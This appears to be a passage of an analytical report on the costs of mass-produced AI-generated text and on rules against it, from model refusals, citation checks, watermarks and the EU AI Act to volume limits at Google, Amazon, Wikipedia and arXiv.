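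Crawford's examples fit some channels better than others. A blog with 50 subscribers takes up little of anyone else's time, so its author can keep it going for years at his own expense. A story sent to a magazine takes up an editor's time whether or not it's good. Suppose that one manuscript in 1,000 is excellent. At ten minutes each, an editor needs 167 hours to find it. If writing becomes easier and the magazine receives ten times as many manuscripts but only two and a half times as many excellent ones, the editor needs 667 hours to find each excellent one. The total number of excellent stories rises, but an editor working the same hours will find fewer of them.

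Crawford responds that we need better tools for finding things, and that AI can help build them. If it can, his case is much stronger. Evidence on search engines partly supports him, since machine-written articles made up a far smaller share of Google's results than of newly published articles. But editors and maintainers still have to do much of this sorting by hand.

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that slop itself has value. It says that people want more content than humans can supply, particularly on subjects too narrow to repay the cost of producing it. It also compares slop to kitsch, which critics dismissed in the 1930s. Some of what the critic Clement Greenberg called kitsch, such as Norman Rockwell's pictures, now has admirers and a museum.

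Content can spread even when it costs society more than it is worth, as long as its producer gains more than they spend. Spam spread for years while costing society about 100 times what it earned. This is a possible answer to Kommers and colleagues, who ask why slop continues to spread if it has so little value. Their point about narrow subjects still holds, because a reader who asks for a story about her own village and enjoys it has gained something, and nobody else has to read it.

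Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, object that the main example in Kommers and colleagues' *Why Slop Matters* is private. It is a child who would enjoy a video of their own father dancing in his underwear. Kommers and colleagues define slop partly as content that people can mass-produce, and one family's joke is weak evidence of what happens when such content floods a public feed. Nishal and colleagues also question whether the demand for slop is real, since platforms design their services to keep people watching. They find the comparison with kitsch too generous, because one could defend spam and clickbait with the same reasoning.

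Nishal and colleagues' most important objection is that Kommers and colleagues count the near-zero cost to the person who writes the prompt but leave out the burden on other people. That burden includes energy use, the privacy of the father in the video and the effect on people who make things by hand. Nishal and colleagues don't estimate how large it is. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what people mean by slop, summarises both positions and treats the wider social consequences as a question researchers are still exploring.

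Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different material. The village story and the dancing father are made for someone who wants them, whereas the magazine's editor never asked for 500 machine-written stories. Whether the audience chose the content is a better guide to who bears the harm than the content's quality.

### What case reports leave out

*Clarkesworld* and curl are well known because the magazine had to close submissions and the software project had to end its bug bounty. An editor who received twenty machine-written stories and simply deleted them wouldn't have made the news, and neither would a small magazine that shut down. We therefore can't tell from these cases how many other magazines or software projects have the same problem, or how severe it is.

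Larger collections of cases also undercount diffuse harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people other than the user, which agrees with the economic argument that costs fall on others. They also added a category for overburdened systems, which they hadn't found in earlier lists of harms. But they warn that their sample is probably unrepresentative, partly because some kinds of harm attract more reports than others. Both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years seldom appear in them.

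Case reports also record the harms but not the benefits. The editor's lost hours are recorded when the magazine closes, but nobody files a report when a nervous applicant writes a better letter or a reader finds an article on an obscure hobby. Estimating the net effect would require measuring both harms and benefits for the same activity. The cover-letter study by Cui and colleagues comes closest, but they leave a full estimate of welfare to future work. They also expect the losses could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have no past reviews for anyone to consult.

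## Rules applied to single outputs

Editors and readers deal with synthetic content after someone has sent or published it. The company that runs a model could act earlier, by making the model refuse some requests or change some of its answers. Under an *output-level rule*, the decision about an output depends only on that output and the request for it. If two people make the same request and the model produces the same text, the decision is therefore the same for both, unless the rule is partly random. The hobby blogger and the site owner both want 600 words on removing wine stains, so the rule has to allow both articles or refuse both.

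The harm from AI-generated articles often depends on how many there are and who publishes them. A rule applied to single outputs can prevent that harm only if the request or the text contains some clue to the total number of articles.

### In the output, in the use or in the sum

A fabricated citation is defective by itself, and looking it up is enough to reject it. (A lookup goes beyond the text, but it needs no count, so we can treat a citation check as an output-level rule.)

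Nothing is wrong with any single one of the 5,000 wine-stain articles. The problem is that one owner posts all of them to win search traffic. Counting his pages would reveal this, and his request might too, if he mentions his plans in it.

AI-generated content can reduce diversity even when every text is good and every writer is honest. Suppose 5,000 people each ask a model for help with a short story, and it gives most of them a similar plot. The similarity is visible only when the stories are compared, and nobody compares them when deciding on one story at a time.

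| Where the defect lies | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In the output | A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | Looking up that reference |
| In the use | 5,000 wine-stain articles on one site | Counting what one publisher posts |
| Only in the sum | Thousands of stories with the same few plots | Comparing what different people received |

One article can have all of these defects. An article that recommends bleach for silk is wrong regardless of what else is published, and it may also be one of 5,000 on its site and repeat the advice of a hundred other sites.

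*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a general version of this point. Großmann argues that alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave in accordance with human intentions or values, doesn't carry over from single systems to the society that uses them. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents behaved worse in groups than alone, though he concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. His example of official filings is closer to the wine-stain site, because AI can make filings easy enough to produce that they overwhelm an agency, even if each one is acceptable.

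### A million requests a day

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's model receives a million requests for articles a day, 300,000 of them from owners of synthetic spam sites. If the spammers' requests read exactly like everyone else's, the model will refuse both groups at the same rate. To stop 60 percent of the spam articles, the company would have to refuse 60 percent of all requests, including 420,000 legitimate ones, and spam would still make up 30 percent of what the model wrote.

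Großmann cites a more formal result of this kind by Mattsson and colleagues. In their game-theoretic model, if an AI system can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users helps the malicious ones too.

Now suppose spam requests differ a little from the others. Spammers might ask more often for particular keywords or for text that will rank high in search results. Suppose a rule based on these clues catches 60 percent of the spam requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the others.

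| Rule | Spam articles stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Spam share of remaining articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Refuse 60% of all requests | 180,000 | 420,000 | 30% |
| Refuse on clues in the request | 180,000 | 35,000 | 15% |

The rule stops about five spam articles for each legitimate request it refuses (180,000 / 35,000 ≈ 5.1). It is worth having if losing a legitimate article does less than about five times as much damage as publishing a spam article, which could well be true. The limit on output-level rules therefore depends on how much can be inferred from a single request.

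The spammers can also change what they reveal. The site owner probably generates his 5,000 requests from one template, so he needs to remove the suspicious words only once. A plumber who innocently asks for a page that will rank well doesn't know about the rule, so he won't change his wording. If the catch rate falls to 20 percent while the rule still refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests, it stops 60,000 spam articles and the ratio drops from 5.1 to 1.7.

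### Checking references before anyone uses them

References are the best case for an output-level rule, because a company can have its model look up each one before showing it to the user. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much this helps. They gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store them.

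The models got 83.6 percent of individual details (such as the year or journal) right, but only 50.9 percent of references entirely right. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models relied heavily on memory even though they could search. Some errors were small, such as a wrong page number. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong, so the reference described a different work.

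In a second step, a program called clibib retrieved the official record of each paper without using a language model, and the model revised its reference to match. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8 percent. That rate was 4.8 percent when the model used the program during its search instead. Since every paper in the test was real, the results don't show how often the models would invent one when asked for sources on a topic.

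Checking references in a finished paper is harder. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references they had already verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong titles, authors or identifying numbers.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
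| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. A third of the references in this test had problems, whereas Zhao and colleagues' estimate implies that only about 27 in 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fabricated. If RefChecker had the same error rates there, it would catch 26 of the 27 and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so only about one flag in 195 would be right. An editor could not reject papers on the basis of these flags. But the sample was small and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document, so the real error rates could be quite different.

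Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the mistakes to software that misreads references in PDF files and to gaps in the databases. A company that checks references as its model writes them avoids the PDF problem because it already has the text. It can also have the model leave out any reference it can't find, which harms the user less than a false accusation would harm an author. But these checks protect only people who use that company's model and keep its references as written. They also don't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

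### Raising the quality of each text

A company could also require every text to meet a quality standard. That might stop the worst articles if software could judge quality reliably, but Shaib and colleagues found that existing tools couldn't reproduce editors' verdicts on slop. The requirement also wouldn't stop the wine-stain site, whose 5,000 articles may all be competent.

AI can also make individual texts better while making them less varied overall. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

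Suppose ten writers produce stories that score 6 out of 10 on average and have ten different plots. With a model's help, their average rises to 7, but eight of them now use the same plot. A rule that accepts only stories scoring at least 6.5 would let most of the assisted stories through and reject many of the unassisted ones. Each writer has a better story, and a magazine that wants just one may be better off, but someone who reads all ten now gets three plots instead of ten. Yu and colleagues' search experiment had a similar pattern, in which the share of correct answers stayed stable while the number of independent sources fell.

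Later experiments don't all agree with Doshi and Hauser. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) also reported that language models made people's ideas more alike. But Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw many ideas from ChatGPT produced more varied ideas as a group, though the individual ideas were no more creative. The effect on variety may therefore depend on how people use the model's suggestions, and a rule about the quality of a single text doesn't control that use.

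Automatic scoring could make the loss of variety worse. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers to open-ended questions, 25 per item. They compared these with scores from language models acting as judges and from *reward models*, which rate answers during training. The automatic scores matched people's ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. If people like two styles equally but the software scores one higher, a threshold based on those scores will remove good texts in the other style. Training on such scores could have the same effect.

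### Deliberate variety

A company can also make a model's answers more varied, without counting outputs, so that people who make the same request get different texts. If a model picks one of ten metaphors at random each time, with equal probability, the chance that any two people get the same one is 10 percent, whether a hundred people ask or a million. A random rule applied to each output can therefore reduce a harm that arises only from many outputs together.

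Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations to 25 models, 50 times each, to see how much variety there is now. They measured how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. This is weak evidence of convergence across the industry because one company makes both, but models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also shared several phrases when describing an iPhone case.

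These figures may make the answers look more alike than they are. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but stated that this isn't a matched comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because both answers discussed the same subject in the same form, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains.

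Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues had asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had found two main groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river, and the rest used many other images. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1 percent were about rivers. Two people who each received one of those 617 answers would both get a river about 72 percent of the time (0.851² ≈ 0.72).

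But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so today if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this in a small pilot with paid participants, but they didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Changing the request can increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on 12 subjects and 15 models. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By their measures, the answers varied considerably more in meaning. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the most effective rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share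 of answers without an identifiable idea also rose, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were still good.

Jiang and colleagues also want changes in training, because otherwise users would have to find the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can add such wording to every request automatically. That would give users some extra variety, though probably less than the measures of meaning suggest.

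Varying a model's output works better for metaphors than for advice on stain removal. If blotting with cold water is the best treatment, a model that recommends something different to each user gives most of them worse advice. Varying only the wording could help the site owner by making his 5,000 articles harder for search engines to group. If every company had its model choose evenly among the same ten metaphors, readers would still encounter only ten.

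### Marking synthetic text

Marking synthetic texts helps people recognise them but does not reduce their number. A company can attach a label to a file, but the label is lost when someone pastes the text into a web page. A *watermark* is a pattern in the wording itself. In one common method, software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves before the model picks one, and slightly raises the probability of one half. The division changes from token to token, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how many tokens came from the favoured halves.

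An 800-token text without a watermark, about the length of a wine-stain article, would have around 400 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 14. If the watermark raises the share to 60 percent, the article has about 480, which is 5.7 standard deviations above chance. Fewer than one in ten million human-written articles would have that many by luck. A 50-token reference would have about 30 favoured tokens instead of 25, which happens by luck about one time in ten. A watermark of this strength can therefore identify whole articles but not single references. Rewriting a text can weaken the watermark.

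Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. In 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the transparency rules took effect on schedule, with one narrow exception for marking by existing generative systems.

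Providers of systems that reached the European market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems have had to comply from the start. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the extra four months don't apply to *deployers*, the people and businesses that use these systems. Since 2 August, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, which probably don't include an article on wine stains. The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is also a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt, another law firm.

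Widespread marking would improve measurements of synthetic content, which now depend on detectors with uncertain error rates. It would also help people who filter training data. If 70 percent of the synthetic English-only pages carried a readable mark and no human-written page did, deleting the marked pages would reduce the synthetic share from 32.8 to about 12.8 percent. That is almost as large a reduction as filtering with Visokay and colleagues' detector would achieve, but without losing any human work. A developer could also use the marks to limit the share of synthetic text in a training set, the kind of cap Feinberg's approach to pollution suggests.

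A mark shows where a text came from, but not whether it's useful or how many others its publisher has posted, so the blogger's article and the site owner's would carry the same mark. A search engine that ranked every marked page lower would demote both, along with accurate translations and pages by people who need help to write well. It could combine the marks with a count of pages per site, but that would no longer be an output-level rule. Readers might also trust unmarked pages too much, although some would be generated by models whose providers ignore the law or by software that people run themselves.

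### When one answer works as a policy

Defenders of output-level rules can reply that a model's decision about a request is in effect a policy. The same model answers millions of people, so if it refuses a certain kind of request, it refuses everyone who makes it. Parfit and Kagan had to explain why an individual should care about an act that probably makes no difference. A company that sets a rule for a million requests doesn't face that problem, because its decision makes a noticeable difference.

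Anthropic builds this idea into the instructions for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants the models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message, and describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". The right policy depends on the stakes. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them. Other tasks are acceptable even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the remaining users is large.

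The same exercise applies to the wine-stain request, where 300 of the 1,000 senders in the invented figures above run spam sites. If each spam article wastes nearly three hours of searchers' time in total, as in the earlier example, the 300 articles waste about 833 hours. If the other 700 articles do no harm, answering everyone is the better policy as long as each saves its writer and readers more than about 1.2 hours in total (833 / 700). An article that takes an hour to write by hand and helps a few dozen people would easily save that much.

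The benefit of legitimate uses is a serious objection to a policy of refusing requests. Anthropic explicitly rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A company can justify refusing 999 curious people to stop one who might build a weapon, because a weapon could do enormous harm. A spam article does so little harm that the benefit of a few useful ones can outweigh it.

Refused users can also turn to another model. Writing about wine stains doesn't take the most advanced model, and the researchers in the search experiment used a small, cheap one for their synthetic articles. Spammers are probably more persistent than hobbyists, because they have money at stake. Suppose 80 percent of the 180,000 refused spam requests succeed elsewhere, while half of the 35,000 wrongly refused users give up. The rule then prevents 36,000 spam articles and 17,500 legitimate ones, a ratio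 of about 2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. If 95 percent of the spam requests succeed elsewhere, the rule prevents only 9,000 spam articles, fewer than the number of legitimate ones it prevents.

This objection is a version of Glover's "if I don't do it, someone else will", and if every company relied on it, none would refuse anything. If all large providers adopted the same rule, people would have fewer alternatives, though they could still run freely available models on their own computers. Anthropic lists counterfactual impact among the things to weigh, along with the severity and breadth of the harm, so its approach gives little weight to a refusal that changes almost nothing.

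Substitution matters much less when a rule improves an answer instead of requiring a refusal. A scientist who receives checked references has no reason to switch to a model that invents them, and a writer won't leave because other users got different metaphors. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic also wants it to avoid contributing to "a homogenization of views", which supports giving users varied answers. Thinking in terms of policies is most useful when users want what the policy provides.

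The exercise also leaves out information the company would need. It describes 1,000 different people who each send one message, but the wine-stain problem comes from one person who sends 5,000. Even a perfect estimate of why people make a request wouldn't show how many articles each of them wants, or how many similar ones are already on the web. The best policy can change as the number on the web grows. By Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, for example, one more synthetic article does more damage to a training set that already contains a lot of synthetic text. A model might therefore need to refuse a request that it should have granted when there was less synthetic text.

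Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions, which a model can't see from a single conversation, and that it uses them to write more specific guidelines for Claude. It could, for example, discover that a third of all requests for stain advice come from a few accounts. If it then told Claude to refuse such requests, the rule would be based on that count, but Claude would still treat the blogger and the site owner alike. Anthropic also tells Claude that it isn't the last line of defence, since the company and the businesses that build on its models can have their own safeguards. These can include account limits, which stop the site owner without refusing the blogger.

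## Rules applied to volume, accounts and venues

A *volume rule* depends on how much an account, a site or a venue has already produced or received, so the blogger and the site owner can get different treatment for identical articles. AI companies can apply volume rules when people generate text, and search engines, shops and archives can apply them when people publish it.

### Limits on what one account can generate

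AI companies already cap how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given period, partly to share out computing capacity. They could also cap articles. A limit of 20 a day wouldn't affect the blogger, but the site owner would need 250 days to generate his 5,000 articles.

The site owner could get around the limit and finish in five days by opening 50 accounts. The company can look for accounts that share a payment card, phone number or request template, but stricter identity checks also shut out honest people who lack the right documents. He could also use an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, so there would be no account to limit.

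A token cap strict enough to prevent the 5,000 articles would also restrict some programmers. The articles come to about 4 million tokens, and a programmer whose AI assistant repeatedly reads a large collection of code can use that many in a day. The company would have to count articles instead, which means inspecting what people write. Even an accurate count would include a novelist's 200 discarded drafts and a shop's descriptions of its 5,000 products. If another business has built a writing app on the model, all of its customers may share one account.

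The AI company knows what an account generated but not what its owner published. Venues can't see what the account generated, but they can count everything they receive, whichever model wrote it. Widespread watermarks would help them count the AI-generated part.

### A search engine, a bookshop and an encyclopedia

Several venues have adopted rules since 2023, though not all of the rules concern volume. For some, there is little public evidence beyond the announcement.

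| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Public evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | More than three new Kindle titles a day from one account | Amazon | Announcement only |
| Google, 2024 | Many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings | Google's software and staff | Google's own estimate and informal counts |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | Signs of unreviewed machine text on a page | Volunteer administrators | Deletion log, but no evaluation |
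| arXiv, 2025 | Computer-science review or position paper without peer review | Moderators | Estimates of what it covers |
| arXiv, 2025–26 | First paper in a section | Moderators and established authors | One quasi-experiment |
| arXiv, May 2026 | One paper with unchecked machine text | Staff and moderators | Announcement and interviews |
| arXiv, October 2026 | More than two submissions a month from one account | arXiv | Three weeks of counts |

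Google's policy comes closest to describing the wine-stain site. In March 2024, Google banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help readers. The ban applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so Google can enforce it without detecting machine text. Between the site owner and the blogger, only the owner breaks the rule. Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results, including any good pages on it.

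Google predicted that its changes that spring would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40 percent, and later put the reduction at 45 percent. It didn't publish the underlying data, and the figure also includes the effect of changes to its ranking system. Soon after the launch, the website developer Ian Nuttall checked a non-random sample of about 49,000 sites and found that 837 of them, or 1.7 percent, had disappeared from Google. Site owners reported another round of penalties in June 2025. Graphite's figures for machine-written articles in Google's results show no fall between 2024 and 2025, but Graphite changed its detector, so the figures are a poor test of Google's changes.

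Google has to infer purpose, which is difficult because a recipe archive and a spam site can both have thousands of similar pages. An honest owner whom Google misjudges may lose months of visitors while appealing. A spammer can start again at a new address, and Bevendorff and colleagues saw new spam sites replace those that Google's updates had removed.

In September 2023, Amazon limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new Kindle titles a day. It said that it hadn't seen a surge in publishing and that few people would be affected, and it allowed exceptions, which a small press with a long back catalogue might need. But a limit this high prevents little, because one account can still publish 1,095 titles a year, and a thousand accounts can publish over a million. Amazon hasn't released figures that would show whether the number of machine-written books fell.

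The English Wikipedia made text quicker to remove instead of limiting its volume. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page immediately, without the usual week of discussion, if it has clear signs that nobody reviewed a language model's output. These signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. This is an output-level rule, but a venue applies it and it saves volunteers time. If 100 of the 400 doubtful articles in the earlier example showed these signs, and each took five minutes to deal with instead of thirty, the volunteers would save about 42 of their 200 hours a month.

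The rule could remove more work by inexperienced contributors than by persistent spammers, because a careful spammer can delete the telltale remarks, while a newcomer with a worthwhile subject may not know that the chatbot invented a reference. Wikipedia's deletion log is public, so researchers could check whether this has happened.

### Screening papers and newcomers at arXiv

In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv announced the change in *Attention Authors* (2025). A review article summarises other people's research and a position paper argues for a view, so a chatbot can write a passable version of either without running an experiment.

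*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examines whether the rule targets the right papers. It estimates language-model use at 21.4 percent for review papers and 14.0 percent for other computer-science papers, but there were only about 12,000 reviews in 2025, compared with 141,000 other papers. By its count, 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers were machine-generated, so even a complete ban on reviews would have removed only about 15 percent of the machine-generated papers. The rule would also have required prior peer review for nearly half of the papers in the Computers and Society category, but only 3 percent of those in Computer Vision.

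Kuhle raises a different objection, which concerns AI summaries that report the majority view. In his model, if an AI repeats a wrong answer in a share *s* of papers and careful papers are right with probability *q*, the majority is still right as long as

s < 1 − 1 / (q(1 + r))

Here *r* is the chance that reviewers accept a paper that contradicts the AI. An archive without peer review has r = 1, so with q = 0.8 the threshold is still 37.5 percent. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the threshold falls to 16.7 percent, and if they accept only a quarter, it falls to zero. A peer-review requirement could therefore make the record less reliable for this purpose, but only if reviewers share the AI's mistake.

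arXiv also made it harder for newcomers to submit. An institutional email address used to be enough in most fields. Since 10 December 2025 in mathematics and 21 January 2026 elsewhere, a newcomer to a section has also needed either an earlier paper there or a personal endorsement from an established author. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, compared the weeks before and after the change in 143 subject categories and estimated that it reduced the rate of first-time submitters by 13.3 percent. The fall was nearly half in economics and quantitative biology, 21 percent in computer science and about 6 percent in mathematics and physics.

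Wang attributes the decline in newcomers to the difficulty of finding endorsers in fields where researchers have few co-authors. Mathematics fits this explanation poorly, because its researchers have the fewest co-authors of any field compared, yet its number of newcomers hardly fell. Wang also suggests that biologists moved to bioRxiv, where daily submissions rose from 178 to 202. But arXiv's quantitative biology section lost fewer than two new submitters a day, so even if they had all moved, they would account for less than a tenth of that rise. The missing newcomers may include both spammers and honest researchers, and Wang didn't assess the quality of either group's papers.

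The endorsement rule didn't stop the growth in mathematics. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions there rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, even though the tighter rule had been in force for nine months. (These figures leave out papers that are also listed under computer science.)

### A ban for one paper and a limit of two

arXiv's best-known sanction is a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked machine text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer-science section, announced it in May 2026, and Tay, a librarian in Singapore, notes that he did so on X instead of on a formal arXiv page. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot's remark left in the text. Dietterich's reasoning, which 404 Media quotes, is that if authors didn't check this, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

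A single output can trigger the ban, which covers everything the author might submit for a year. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to the submission, but it wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's mistake. After the year, many authors have to get papers, typically three, through peer review before arXiv will take them. As Sakai and colleagues feared, the rule could punish authors who copied a false reference from a published paper or a Google Scholar entry, although arXiv considers appeals.

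The ban's deterrent effect depends on how often arXiv catches offenders. Suppose that checking a paper's references takes two hours and that a year's ban is as bad for the author as losing 200 hours. If one unchecked paper in 20 has a fabricated reference and arXiv catches one such paper in five, the chance of a ban is 1 percent and the expected loss is two hours, just enough to make checking worthwhile. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. In its announcement and interviews, arXiv doesn't say how many suspensions it has issued or how many false references it found before and after the ban.

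arXiv then limited volume directly. Since 1 October 2026, each account has been able to make two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. In September, arXiv had received a record 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they still take up moderators' time, according to The Insider, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it.

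In its first three weeks, the limit had no visible effect on total submissions. Contaldi reports 31,672 submissions by 23 October, or about 1,860 per weekday, compared with about 1,830 in September. He had expected a modest effect because two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from a larger number of authors, and only 18 percent came from each author writing more. At most 23.5 percent of September's mathematics papers could have been affected, since the rest had no author with three or more papers that month. This figure overstates the likely effect, because an author with three papers would lose only one.

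Contaldi's paper is an example of what the new tools can do, since an AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction in less than four hours. The paper is an early preprint, and three weeks is a short test. Most people who exceed a monthly limit will do so late in the month, and October's total might have been even higher without the limit.

Dietterich gives a different reason for the limit. The Insider quotes him as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This can be true even if most of the growth comes from people with one or two papers each. arXiv's published totals closely match the number of papers in its public database, so they seem to leave out most rejected manuscripts. The limit might therefore have saved moderators a lot of work without changing those totals much.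 Figures on rejections and support tickets before and after October would show whether it did.

An upload limit is most likely to be unfair to a researcher who works alone and finishes three good papers in a month. A team can divide its uploads among its members, as the academic blogger telescoper (2026) predicts large collaborations will do. More authors are also working alone. Contaldi found 70 percent more single-author mathematics papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

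### Charging for the outside cost

A venue could let people submit as much as they like but charge them for the time others spend dealing with it. A charge equal to the cost that one more submission imposes on others is a *Pigouvian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. In the earlier magazine example, the charge would be $5 for the editor's time, which would deter anyone with less than about a 1 in 40 chance of selling a $200 story.

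That includes many honest beginners. With a $5 fee per story and $200 paid for each sale, a writer who sells one story in ten would pay $50 in fees per sale, but a writer who sells one in a hundred would pay $500. The fee is also harder to afford on a low income, though the story takes the editor no longer to read. A magazine could waive the fee for a writer's first few stories, but that would give people a reason to open new accounts.

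A refundable deposit is easier on honest writers. Suppose the magazine holds $20 with each story and keeps it only if an editor judges the story machine-written junk. If editors wrongly judge 2 percent of honest stories that way, an honest writer loses an average of 40 cents per story. A spammer who forfeits the deposit nine times in ten loses an average of $18. But a writer still needs $20 to spare, and if editors misjudge people who write in a second language 20 percent of the time, they lose an average of $4 per story. The magazine also gains from every deposit it keeps, so it would need an impartial way to settle disputes.

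Taxing web pages is harder because no editor's time sets the rate. In the earlier example, each filler page took up a total of nearly three hours of searchers' time. At $10 an hour, that would justify a tax of about $28 a page, or $139,000 for the whole site. The site owner would give up, but so might the blogger, who earns nothing from his article even if it saves readers more time than they spend reading it. Exempting the first ten pages would spare him and would also make the tax a volume rule.

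In *Misinformation as Information Pollution*, Kazemi and Mihalcea (2023) propose taxing social media companies rather than their users. Each company could then choose how to reduce misinformation, for example by charging troublesome users or accepting less advertising revenue. Kazemi and Mihalcea doubt that anyone can estimate the correct tax rate, since economists struggle to do so even for carbon emissions. They suggest setting a target for misinformation and choosing taxes to meet it, counting only posts that have spread widely. They leave the definition of misinformation open, but no reasonable definition would include an accurate article on wine stains.

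Governments also use tradable permits against pollution. They cap the total, divide it into permits and let polluters trade them, which is one way to carry out Feinberg's allocation. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* notes that a cap on information pollution is hard to define, and that a badly defined one could strengthen the largest platforms.

### Who should set the limit

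Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the story of the herders and their shared pasture famous. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail, because herders who held back would lose out to those who didn't. His remedies were private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws. By his reasoning, an editor can't rely on people to stop sending machine-written stories because she asks them to.

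Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users have often managed shared resources themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. This rule limited volume, and the villagers could check compliance by counting cows. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that users helped to write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and increased with repeated offences.

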